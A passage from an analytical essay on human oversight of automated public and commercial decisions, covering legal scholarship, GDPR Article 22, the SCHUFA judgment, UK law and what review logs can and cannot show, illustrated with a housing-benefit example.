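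Crootof and colleagues use a medical example to show how an answer that is correct in general can be wrong in a particular case. Software might estimate a treatment's risk by assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. A physician who knows about the refusal can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment.

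In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a moral reason to keep human judgment in the process. He calls it individual justice, the idea that an authority should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical model has to generalise, because it treats a new applicant according to what happened to earlier applicants with similar recorded features. Adding features makes the comparison finer, but the model still compares the applicant with other people. Binns also recognises that an official who makes an exception for one person may end up treating similar people differently.

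Huq (2020), an American legal scholar, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that generalisation by itself wrongs anyone. He points out that human judgment relies on generalisations too, and that a machine can receive evidence about an individual. He does draw a narrower distinction between kinds of evidence, using the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this can bet that the screen was blue at noon. A friend who walked past at noon and saw a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it had been another colour. Huq thinks the difference matters when the state holds people responsible for past conduct in order to deter others, since a penalty based only on group statistics falls on people whatever they did. He sees no such objection to predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.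 On this view, an office needs evidence about the individual more when it accuses a claimant of fraud than when it forecasts how many tenants will fall into arrears.

Much official work leaves little room for discretion. Huq observes that the law often fixes the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, so a person has little to gain by raising others. The housing rule is largely like this. The caseworker may not pay someone above the income limit out of sympathy. But the claimant is asking for a correction rather than an exception. She says a redundancy payment is in the wrong category, and even a strict rule requires someone to categorise it correctly. Routine cases are also hard to separate from unusual ones beforehand, because the record often omits what makes a case unusual.

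Huq uses American sentencing to show that discretion has a mixed record. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial disparities. These judges were deciding cases themselves rather than approving a queue of decisions, so the evidence counts against discretion for caseworkers as well as overseers.

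The caseworker can at least find out that a case is unusual, because she can ask why the claimant's income rose in March and hear about the redundancy. The overseer has as much legal discretion but sees only the total, so she has no reason to use it. Koulu cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure, its silences and pauses, may create the room that discretion needs. A queue that allows five minutes per case removes most of that room. An overseer who could open the payslips and telephone the claimant would regain some of it, but she would then be doing much of the caseworker's job.

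### The experience of being heard

Koulu's second human element is the encounter, which people traditionally picture as a day in court. It gives practical meaning to the right to be heard. It also meets an emotional need that court reformers have long stressed.

Much of the support for this idea comes from research on procedural justice, which examines how people judge the way an authority treats them, apart from whether they win. The field is associated with the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler. Huq quotes Tyler and Yuen Huo, who reported in 2002 that people defer more readily to police and courts when they think officials act fairly and have trustworthy motives. The field's best-known practical claim is that people who have had a chance to be heard are more likely to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes that Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the evidence for this in 2017,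 but their challenge concerns later compliance, so it has less bearing on whether a claimant feels fairly treated.

This research is about how officials treat people, so it does not show that people would feel unheard by a machine. Crootof and colleagues cite more direct evidence, a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, also mentions research in which people regarded human judges as fairer than AI judges. However, The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* raises the possibility that the public will eventually call for governments to use AI, and Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary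 to our children.

Huq also argues that concern for dignity can favour machines. In a mass system such as welfare, a claimant may spend a few minutes in front of a powerful stranger who goes through their failings and may dislike them. Some people would find an impersonal machine less humiliating. This seems right about some claimants, but it is a reason to let people choose between a form and a meeting. It doesn't show that those who want a meeting are wrong about its value.

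The value of an encounter also depends on what the person on the other side can do. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that human oversight can bring empathy into decisions, and give the example of a teacher whose student keeps doing badly. By talking to the student, she may learn of an undiagnosed mental health problem or of younger siblings who need care at home, and she can then extend deadlines, change the form of assessment or arrange support. The example is persuasive, but the teacher is hardly an overseer, because she knows the student, starts the conversation and has several remedies to offer. A colleague who approved a list of computer-marked grades would see only a low mark.

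In the benefits office, the caseworker's interview gives the claimant a hearing, though a bad interview may leave her feeling worse than a letter would. The overseer gives her no hearing, and she may never learn that the overseer exists. An office could make a hearing part of the overseer's job by inviting claimants to comment before refusing their claims. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the right to express a point of view separately from the right to human intervention, which suggests that its drafters did not assume human intervention would include a chance to be heard.

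Under Nevada's plan, the claimant would still speak at a hearing, but software would produce the first assessment of her testimony. Whether that counts as being heard depends on how thoroughly the referee reviews the transcript before signing the decision.

### Reasons from someone who has considered the case

A refusal letter that gives reasons lets the claimant decide whether to accept the outcome or challenge it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, quoted by Huq, also calls reason-giving "a way of showing respect for the subject". Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that humans could give reasons but algorithmic systems often could not, because even a system's designers may be unable to explain its output.

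The Nevada tool would write its own analysis, so the ability to write a reasoned text no longer separates people from software. A person can still add a connection between the text and the decision. When the caseworker writes that the claimant's income was too high, she is reporting what led her to refuse. Researchers dispute how far people know their own reasons and how far they make them up afterwards, so the connection isn't perfect. But the claimant can ask the caseworker about the redundancy payment, and she can recognise that her reason was bad.

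An overseer can also give reasons in this sense, provided she has the evidence and enough time to read it. If she reads it and agrees with the software's draft, she can adopt the draft's reasons as her own, much as a judge adopts a draft by an assistant. If she reads only the draft, her signature falsely indicates to the claimant that someone considered the case. The claimant can't tell from the letter alone whether she read the evidence.

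Huq doubts that the need for reasons can support a right to a human decision. Governments do many things without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns down most requests to hear a case without an explanation, and police often stop people on the street without one. He also argues that machine decisions rest on human reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goals.

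His comparison with unexplained decisions shows that the law does not always require reasons, but people claiming basic support have a stronger case for them than most. The point about designers is only partly convincing. Their reasons may explain why the software uses tax records, but not why it counted this claimant's redundancy payment as regular income, because the designers never considered her. Software could perhaps explain that well enough, and Huq mentions tools that explain the outputs of other algorithms. But an explanation is of limited use to the claimant unless a person or a system can also reconsider the decision.

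### A judge who could be in the claimant's place

Huq's criticisms have less force against an argument that doesn't depend on how well people decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) hold that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be tried in the same kind of court under the same law. In their view, this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic and makes it a form of self-rule. Machines don't face trial or go to prison, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

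In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) describe role-reversibility as a deontic reason for human judgment, meaning one that rests on duty and would hold even if machines produced better results by every utilitarian measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and they consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

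Before that article appeared, Huq wrote that mercy was a poor basis for a right because, by definition, nobody is entitled to it. Mercy has also become rare in criminal justice, where the case for it is strongest, so he found it odd to start reviving it in algorithmic decisions. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could accept that no defendant has a right to mercy and still insist on a judge who is capable of it.

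A more serious objection is that role-reversibility may matter only because people who might have to live under their own decisions have a motive to decide fairly. If appeals or independent tests made a machine just as fair, there would be less need for a judge who shares the risk. The disagreement is then about how citizens govern themselves. A machine that applies the laws faithfully may be acceptable if citizens govern themselves only by making those laws, but not if they also do so by judging one another.

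The argument is strongest for juries, which consist of ordinary citizens. It is weaker for the benefits office, whose staff have steady salaries and are less likely than most people to need housing support. Still, the caseworker could lose her job and apply, and so could the overseer. On a literal reading, role-reversibility therefore applies fully to oversight, because it requires only that the overseer could herself become a claimant. But an official who approved several hundred refusals without opening a file would also meet that requirement. To think "that could be me", she has to be thinking about a particular claimant, and working through a queue gives her little occasion to do so.

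### Nine roles for the human in the loop

A legislature that wants one of these goods should therefore choose a person who can provide it. Crootof and colleagues found that lawmakers rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, some admirable and some not, and one person often fills several at once. They state what a few of the roles require, and the other requirements in the table follow from their descriptions.

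| Role | What the person is there to do | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt outputs to a situation, counter bias | Evidence and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Practised skills and a working override |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it, but not the power to change it |
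| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Attention to that person |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Power, information, judgment and time, if the responsibility is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Presence |
| Friction | Slow the system or its adoption | A step that the system cannot skip |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Employment |
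| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Knowledge of both the users and the software |

The three versions of the corrective role call for different skills. The error about the redundancy payment is an ordinary factual one, which someone with the payslips could catch. The patient who refuses blood needs a doctor who knows his circumstances. Bias often appears only in a pattern across many decisions, so an analyst reviewing a thousand files is more likely to notice it than a caseworker handling a single claim.

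A person who suits one role may be useless in another. A patient counter clerk who explains the benefits software well can fill the interface role, but she cannot correct a mistake if she has no access to the decision. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do". The analyst who finds bias may improve thousands of decisions but never hear from a claimant.

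The roles a human plays can also conflict. A human check can provide friction by slowing a system down, but the delay may leave people waiting for money they are owed. Professionals may defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, when better software would correct more. Crootof and colleagues think dignity and the need for justification might still be reasons to keep a judge at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do. They see much less need for a human on those grounds when a defence system shoots down a missile.

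The AI Act leaves these choices largely open. Crootof and colleagues, who examined the draft Act, read its concern with health and safety as being about correcting errors, while protecting fundamental rights can include protecting dignity. An overseer could do everything Article 14 lists without communicating with a claimant.

### Huq's case against a general right

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official discovered the mistake, and only because she or he looked into the result. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and regards it as the strongest kind of example in favour of a right to a human decision. He still rejects the right, because he thinks it should not be judged by one person's case.

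Huq asks what would happen if everyone in Taylor's position could demand a human review. Reviewers would correct some wrong refusals, but they could also overturn correct ones. Those who asked for a review might be the people with the most money, education or confidence. Some would lie, and reviewers would struggle to tell them from people like Taylor. Money paid by mistake would not be available to others in need. He concludes that authorities should audit and repair the system, and that courts should enforce a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

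Huq's argument depends heavily on whether people reviewing a machine's decisions add more errors than they remove, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that reviewers will have trouble telling good claims from bad. The housing claimant's case is easier, because a letter from her former employer would settle it. A repair to the system next year would also come too late to help with this month's rent. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help reveal faults in a system, which is a reason to combine them with audits instead of choosing between them.

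In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) challenge the premise, common in arguments for automation, that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative component, which covers many of the questions that courts resolve. The dispute is mostly about which official decisions have such a component. It is plainly present in deciding whether a parent can keep a child and almost absent from adding up three months of income.

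The Regulatory Review summarises Huq's position as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. That summary does not define "better". If accuracy is all that counts, software should replace the caseworker as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than she does. Someone who also values a hearing might accept a few more mistakes to keep it, but many more would be hard to justify to the people who went unpaid as a result.

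Koivisto makes a related criticism of human exceptionalism in legal thinking. In Verfassungsblog, she and Schwemer apply it to EU technology laws, which they think rest on trust in people and a belief that machines are unknowable. Humans are flawed too, but in ways that seem familiar. Legislators risk keeping bad practices because those practices are human, and overlooking improvements from well-designed automation. Koivisto and Schwemer also think that Article 14 requires almost superhuman abilities of overseers. The criticism is fair against any law based on the assumption that people will be more accurate. It applies less strongly to role-reversibility, which requires only that the judge share the claimant's position, however fallible the judge may be.

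Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the purposes behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". He still wants people involved, and proposes legal mechanisms that would place them before, after and above the loop, as well as or instead of inside it. In the housing case, tenants could help decide which payments count as income before the city buys the software, a caseworker could hear challenges to the software's refusals, and the council could withdraw the software.

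## What a record of human involvement shows

Outsiders almost never see what a reviewer does with a file, so claimants, inspectors and judges have to rely on records to tell whether she added discretion, a hearing or honest reasons to the decision. The benefits office might produce a log of who opened which refusal, a certificate from the reviewer's training course and a monthly report on how often staff reversed the software's decisions. According to the log, an official opened the housing claimant's refusal at 10.42 and approved the refusal at 10.43.

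### Four facts about a review

Someone who reads that entry could take it to mean any of four things:

- An official was *present*. She had the refusal on her screen before the letter went out.
- She *could have changed* it, because she had the authority, information and time to pay the claim instead.
- She *examined* it, meaning that she looked at the evidence and reached a view of her own.
- She *improved the outcome*. Across all the refusals she reviewed, the office made fewer mistakes than it would have made without her.

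The entry establishes only that she was present, or at least that somebody was using her login.

People often take part in automated decisions without the power to change them or without reviewing them properly, and a record that they took part would still be accurate. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, describes several cases. When the British exams regulator Ofqual adjusted school grades with an algorithm in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Poland, a profiling system sorted jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients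 after matching their reported incomes with tax data. Staff could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

| Record | Was someone present? | Could they have changed the decision? | Did they examine the case? | Did they improve the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of openings and approvals | Yes | No evidence | Very short times can rule it out, but long ones prove nothing | No evidence |
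| Training certificate | No evidence | Some evidence of competence, none of authority | No evidence | No evidence |
| Override rate | Yes, where there were reversals | Yes, where there were reversals | No evidence | No evidence |

An override rate above zero shows that staff had the authority to reverse some decisions, though they may have had it for small claims and not for large ones. A rate of zero is harder to interpret. The software may have made no mistakes, the staff may have lacked authority to override it, or nobody may have been paying attention.

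A training certificate shows that the official once learned how to read tax records, but not that she had time to use what she learned or that her manager let her act on it. Levitina (2024, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*) argues that organisations should also assess their reviewers' performance and include the results in the impact assessments that data protection law already requires. Those results would be better evidence than a certificate, provided that the assessors checked some of the reviewers' decisions.

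### Evidence of the power to intervene

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains why an ordinary log cannot establish that a person was able to intervene. The technical report concerns AI systems that choose their own steps, but the reasoning applies equally to a benefits office. A person could intervene only if they held authority when the system acted and had enough time to use it. An ordinary log lists what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Two offices could therefore have identical logs even if staff in one could pay a claim themselves and staff in the other needed a manager's signature.

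Janssen argues that a record can settle such a question only if it also links events to legal categories, for example by identifying a user as an authorised reviewer, and contains the relation on which the answer depends. Here, the record must show that her authority was in force, with enough time left, when the letter went out. Janssen demonstrates this with constructed examples and plans to test it by giving different kinds of record to three panels of experts, but has not reported results. The argument covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, not statistical properties such as fairness, so it would not help to establish whether a reviewer improved outcomes.

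A working button may also have less effect than it appears to. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model human involvement using an idea from the theory of computation, a machine that pauses to ask an outside "oracle" a question. They call a question to the human "real" only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same possible results. If the machine asks no real questions, the human is doing "trivial monitoring" and can halt the process but not otherwise affect its output.

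Benefits software could ask an official to confirm a claimant's rent, postcode and household size, log the answers, and then issue the same refusal whatever the official typed. The official would appear from the log to have been heavily involved, and an inspector would have to analyse the program to find out that the answers made no difference. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to halt a system can still be important for safety. It is less useful to a claimant, because stopping a refusal does not grant her the benefit.

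Much of a good overseer's work also goes unrecorded. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. If a refusal requires an official's signature, the signature is a cause of every refusal, even when the official signs routinely. But an overseer on the loop who watches closely and rightly lets a refusal stand has no effect on it. Unlike a colleague who has stopped looking, she would have caught a bad refusal, but a log of what happened does not show what she would have done.

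Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form a judgment independently of a system from people who form it through the system. An official who reads the payslips before looking at the software's answer provides a check on it. An official who knows the case only from the software's summary may think hard and sincerely agree with the refusal without providing any independent check, yet she could honestly tick a box marked "I have considered this case".

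### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and an official reviews every refusal. Reviewer A picks 100 refusals at random and reverses them. A fifth of the refusals are wrong, so about 20 of her reversals correct a mistake and about 80 pay someone who doesn't qualify. Reviewer B also reverses 100, but she is good at spotting misclassified income, so she corrects 90 mistakes and makes 10 new ones.

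| | Before review | After Reviewer A | After Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | – | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | – | 10% | 10% |
| Eligible people still unpaid | 200 | 180 | 110 |
| Ineligible people paid | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Total errors | 200 | 260 | 120 |

Both leave a log with 1,000 openings, 900 approvals and 100 reversals. If they work at the same pace, an inspector with only the logs could not tell that one added 60 errors and the other removed 80.

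If the software makes *E* errors and a reviewer reverses *r* refusals, *c* of them correctly, the number of errors after review is *E* − *c* + (*r* − *c*), or *E* + *r* − 2*c*. Review therefore reduces the total only if more than half of the reversals are correct. The override rate gives *r* but not *c*, so with 200 initial errors and 100 reversals, the final number could be anything from 100 to 300.

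A reviewer who reverses decisions at random, without examining any claims, can improve outcomes if the software is wrong more than half the time. If the software had wrongly refused 600 of the 1,000 claims, Reviewer A's random reversals would correct about 60 mistakes and create about 40, reducing the number of mistakes from 600 to about 580.

The totals in the table also give the two kinds of error equal weight, which a city council might reject. Leaving an eligible family without rent money is arguably worse than paying someone just over the income limit. Reviewer A helped 20 eligible people but caused 80 wrongful payments, so the council could regard her work as an improvement if it thought a wrongful refusal more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment. Reviewer B's work would be worthwhile even if the council thought a wrongful payment almost nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.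 Nobody can decide whether a reviewer improved the outcome without a substantive standard for which errors matter and how much.

Override rates still put an upper limit on how many wrongful refusals staff have corrected, because staff cannot correct more refusals than they reverse. If they reverse only ten refusals in a thousand, and a separate check finds that 200 were wrong, then at least 190 eligible people remain unpaid. The separate check is essential because, if the software had made only ten mistakes, the same override rate could mean that staff had corrected them all.

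In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The law might then treat their decisions as solely automated. A high rate of agreement was a reason to look further but did not settle the matter by itself. Similar caution is needed with reviewers who often disagree, because if managers set staff a target of reversing one refusal in ten, Reviewer A's method would quickly meet it.

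An inspector could tell the two reviewers apart by deciding a small sample of their cases again. In a sample of 20 reversals from each, she would expect about four of Reviewer A's to be correct and 18 of Reviewer B's. She would also have to sample the approvals, of which 20% are wrong for Reviewer A and about 12% for Reviewer B. This would take far more work than reading a log.

### More than a token gesture

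The standard legal test of human involvement comes from the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines on Article 22, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Working Party warned organisations against escaping the restriction on automated decisions through a "token gesture". Levitina adds that, under the guidelines, a decision still counts as automated if staff apply a computer-generated profile without substantial influence on the result. Reviewers must also consider sources of information besides the system's output. The same standard applies whether a person takes part before the decision or intervenes afterwards at someone's request. The ICO likewise told organisations that the safeguards for automated decisions could not be token gestures.

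As written, this test requires a reviewer to have authority and examine the evidence, as well as be present. Reviewer A fails it because she looks at no evidence. But she has the same job title, training and authority as Reviewer B, so an organisation that had to defend her work could produce the same documents for her as for Reviewer B. The test also does not cover results, so a competent official who conscientiously consults several sources and still makes things worse would pass.

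Organisations have a reason to interpret the test for human involvement loosely. Levitina explains that a company may add a human to the process and conclude that Article 22 no longer applies and that it need not tell people about the automation. People who do not know that software shaped a decision are unlikely to challenge the quality of the human review. She warns of "compliance washing", in which organisations put meeting the formal rules ahead of protecting the people concerned.

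### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, concerned a human decision that followed an automated one. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions. If so, Article 22 did not apply to the agency, because it only supplied the score.

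The Court rejected this argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court worried that under a narrower reading, the agency would escape the rules because it did not make the final decision, and the bank would be unable to explain the score because it did not have the information.

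The Court looked at how closely refusals followed the score, rather than at what a bank clerk did with each application. A human's presence therefore matters much less, and an organisation cannot easily avoid Article 22 by putting a passive employee at the end of the process.

But the judgment sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use scores, so the judgment does not show how to prove such reliance when the parties dispute it. The Court also stressed that the case involved three parties, which distinguishes it from one where a benefits office runs its own software and makes its own decisions, though a similar argument might apply there.

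A test based on agreement cannot distinguish the two reviewers either, because both leave 90% of the refusals in place. An office that wanted to show that it did not draw strongly on its software could reverse more refusals, but random reversals would lower the agreement rate as much as correct ones.

Two other parts of the judgment matter for the housing claimant. Drawing on the GDPR's preamble, the Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include the right to human intervention, which Article 22(3) guarantees only for decisions based on contract or consent. Such a law must also require measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, which are closer to substantive standards than the right to human intervention is. The Court also repeated that an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's general principles, which is one reason to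 keep records of human involvement.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The UK has now written the qualitative test into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. Like the SCHUFA judgment, the test therefore takes account of the machine's influence as well as the person's role.

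With Parliament's approval, a minister may also make regulations that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. The regulations could exclude token reviews, but they could also declare that a particular kind of sign-off is enough, which would make a log of those sign-offs conclusive evidence of meaningful involvement.

The Act requires less of the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never took it.

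For everyone else, much depends on guidance from the ICO, which published a draft in March 2026, according to its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

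The British test also determines which rights people have. The ICO's document on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, explains that employers can either involve a human meaningfully, in which case the rules on automated decisions do not apply, or let software decide and provide the safeguards in the Act. Those safeguards include telling applicants about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written by London's public-sector technology office with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other duties of review and transparency will often apply to decisions outside these rules. Even so, an employer that can show meaningful involvement has fewer obligations to the people it rejects. If its evidence is misleading, those people get neither the safeguards nor real human judgment.

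### Definitions that include results

The EDPS sets a higher standard than either the Working Party or the British Act. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It defines "effective" oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, particularly by preventing or reducing harm and promoting fairness. Reviewer B meets both definitions, while Reviewer A meets neither, even if she has full authority and every available certificate.

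These definitions are not binding. The EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, and a court applying Article 22 would have little reason to read "meaningful" as requiring that human involvement improve results. An official who gives a claimant a fair hearing and then makes an honest mistake has surely been meaningfully involved. It is clearer to use "meaningful" for the legal test of power and examination, and "effective" for results.

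The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the process is automated and treat the system as though it acted by itself. An organisation that followed this advice would not assume that a person made a decision just because a person signed it. It would still need to find out how heavily its staff relied on the system, and an agreement rate cannot show whether they deferred to the system or reached the same conclusion independently.

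### Decisions about Uber drivers

The largest recent case on automated decisions did not test these distinctions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and had not told them enough about it. Uber has since stopped the practice, but it has appealed, so the courts may reach a different view.

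The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, made a collective complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL (*Automated decisions*, CNIL, 2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

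According to the authority, no person was present for the decisions, so even the first of the four facts was missing. The fine shows that leaving humans out can be very expensive, but not how much a reviewer must do. A company that wanted only to avoid a similar fine might hire people to click "approve".

An earlier case about Uber suggests that this would be risky. In 2021 Amsterdam's district court accepted the company's account that employees in a risk team had decided to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, considering much the same arrangement, wanted evidence of what those employees had contributed and found their involvement to be little more than symbolic.

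### Why records come to stand for results

In *Working Law* (2016), the American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman offers a reason why judges might take the first court's approach. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but did not spell out what employers had to do. Edelman describes how employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices. She calls these symbolic structures, because they signal attention to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination. Personnel managers and lawyers came to see them as what compliance meant. Judges then began to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked, so much of the law's meaning came from the organisations it regulated.

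Edelman and several colleagues tested part of this account in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), a study of about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred more to such structures over time. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout and when the court would otherwise have had to rule on features of an organisation it could not observe.

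The same conditions exist for human oversight. "Meaningful" and "effective" are vague terms, and organisations have to decide how to comply before courts have explained them. Compliance staff can readily supply a review policy, a training programme and a log. A judge cannot observe whether an official examined a file, and the person who complains is often a welfare claimant or a driver with little money for lawyers. If Edelman's pattern recurs, judges will gradually accept those records as oversight. Her theory allows that symbolic structures can also work, but the danger is that courts stop checking which ones do.

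In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of the quality of its work. This takes less effort, because an auditor does not have to repeat the work or be an expert in it. But it requires the organisation to produce records that an auditor can follow, and staff may change how they work to produce them. An audit can then give the public assurance about the control system while revealing little about the quality of the service.

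In the benefits office, an auditor of this kind would confirm that a policy requires human review of every refusal and that the log shows 1,000 reviews for 1,000 refusals, so both reviewers would pass. A manager preparing for the next audit would have good reason to make sure every review was logged, but less reason to request more payslips.

Neither theory comes from research on automated decisions, and the European evidence so far is mixed. The Court of Justice in SCHUFA and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal both looked beyond the human decision-maker's formal role. But courts have not yet had to apply Article 14 of the AI Act, and the pattern Edelman described took decades to develop.

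The ICO's documents show why an organisation's own account of human involvement may be unreliable. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because many systems retain some human involvement. But in its work on recruitment, it found that many employers who automate hiring were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to a passage quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. If employers also misjudge what their staff contribute to decisions outside recruitment, the 1% figure is too low.

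The same assessment cites research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and cover uses of AI that make no decisions about people. They are evidence that most organisations believe, or want to report, that somebody checks, but they don't show how many mistakes the checkers find.

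### Records as evidence for a later challenge

Records are still useful. Without them, the housing claimant could not find out whether anyone had opened her file, and the office could describe its review however it liked. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA arose because she could not get the information she needed to question her score. The duty to demonstrate compliance also helps the person affected, because an organisation that cannot produce evidence of a proper review is in a weak position before a regulator or court.

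A record is often better evidence that an official did not examine a case than that she did. If a log shows that she approved 400 refusals in an hour, she had an average of nine seconds for each, and a certificate would not make it plausible that she read the payslips. An entry showing that she kept a file open for half an hour is much weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have been doing something else.

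A challenge is more likely to succeed if the office has kept the material behind the decision, not just a record that someone reviewed it. To test whether Reviewer A or Reviewer B handled a batch of claims, an investigator would need the software's output, the evidence available to the reviewer, the reviewer's decision and a later finding of who actually qualified. Janssen's additions would help to show whether the reviewer had the authority and time to act. Janssen acknowledges that such a file can still be incomplete or dishonest. It also contains sensitive financial information, and the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Deleting payslips promptly protects claimants' privacy but makes reviewers' mistakes harder to find.

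The 10.42 entry could therefore help the claimant, even though it does not show that the official reviewed her case well. One minute is long enough to compare the income figure with the limit, but probably too short to trace where the figure came from. The claimant's lawyer could produce a letter from the claimant's former employer confirming the redundancy payment, and ask the official what she looked at during that minute.

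## Whether overseers correct mistakes

Even if the official who approved the housing claimant's refusal had spent half an hour on the file instead of a minute, she might still have missed that the software had counted a redundancy payment as regular income. The office's records can't be used to tell whether she would have caught the mistake, because the office does not know which of its refusals are wrong. Researchers can get closer to an answer by asking people to review decisions for which the researchers already know the right answers, or by studying real cases in which a system malfunctioned.

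In the second half of his 2022 article, Green argues that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them. He drew on research published up to 2021, including work on pilots, plant operators and people using predictive algorithms, and ran no new experiment.

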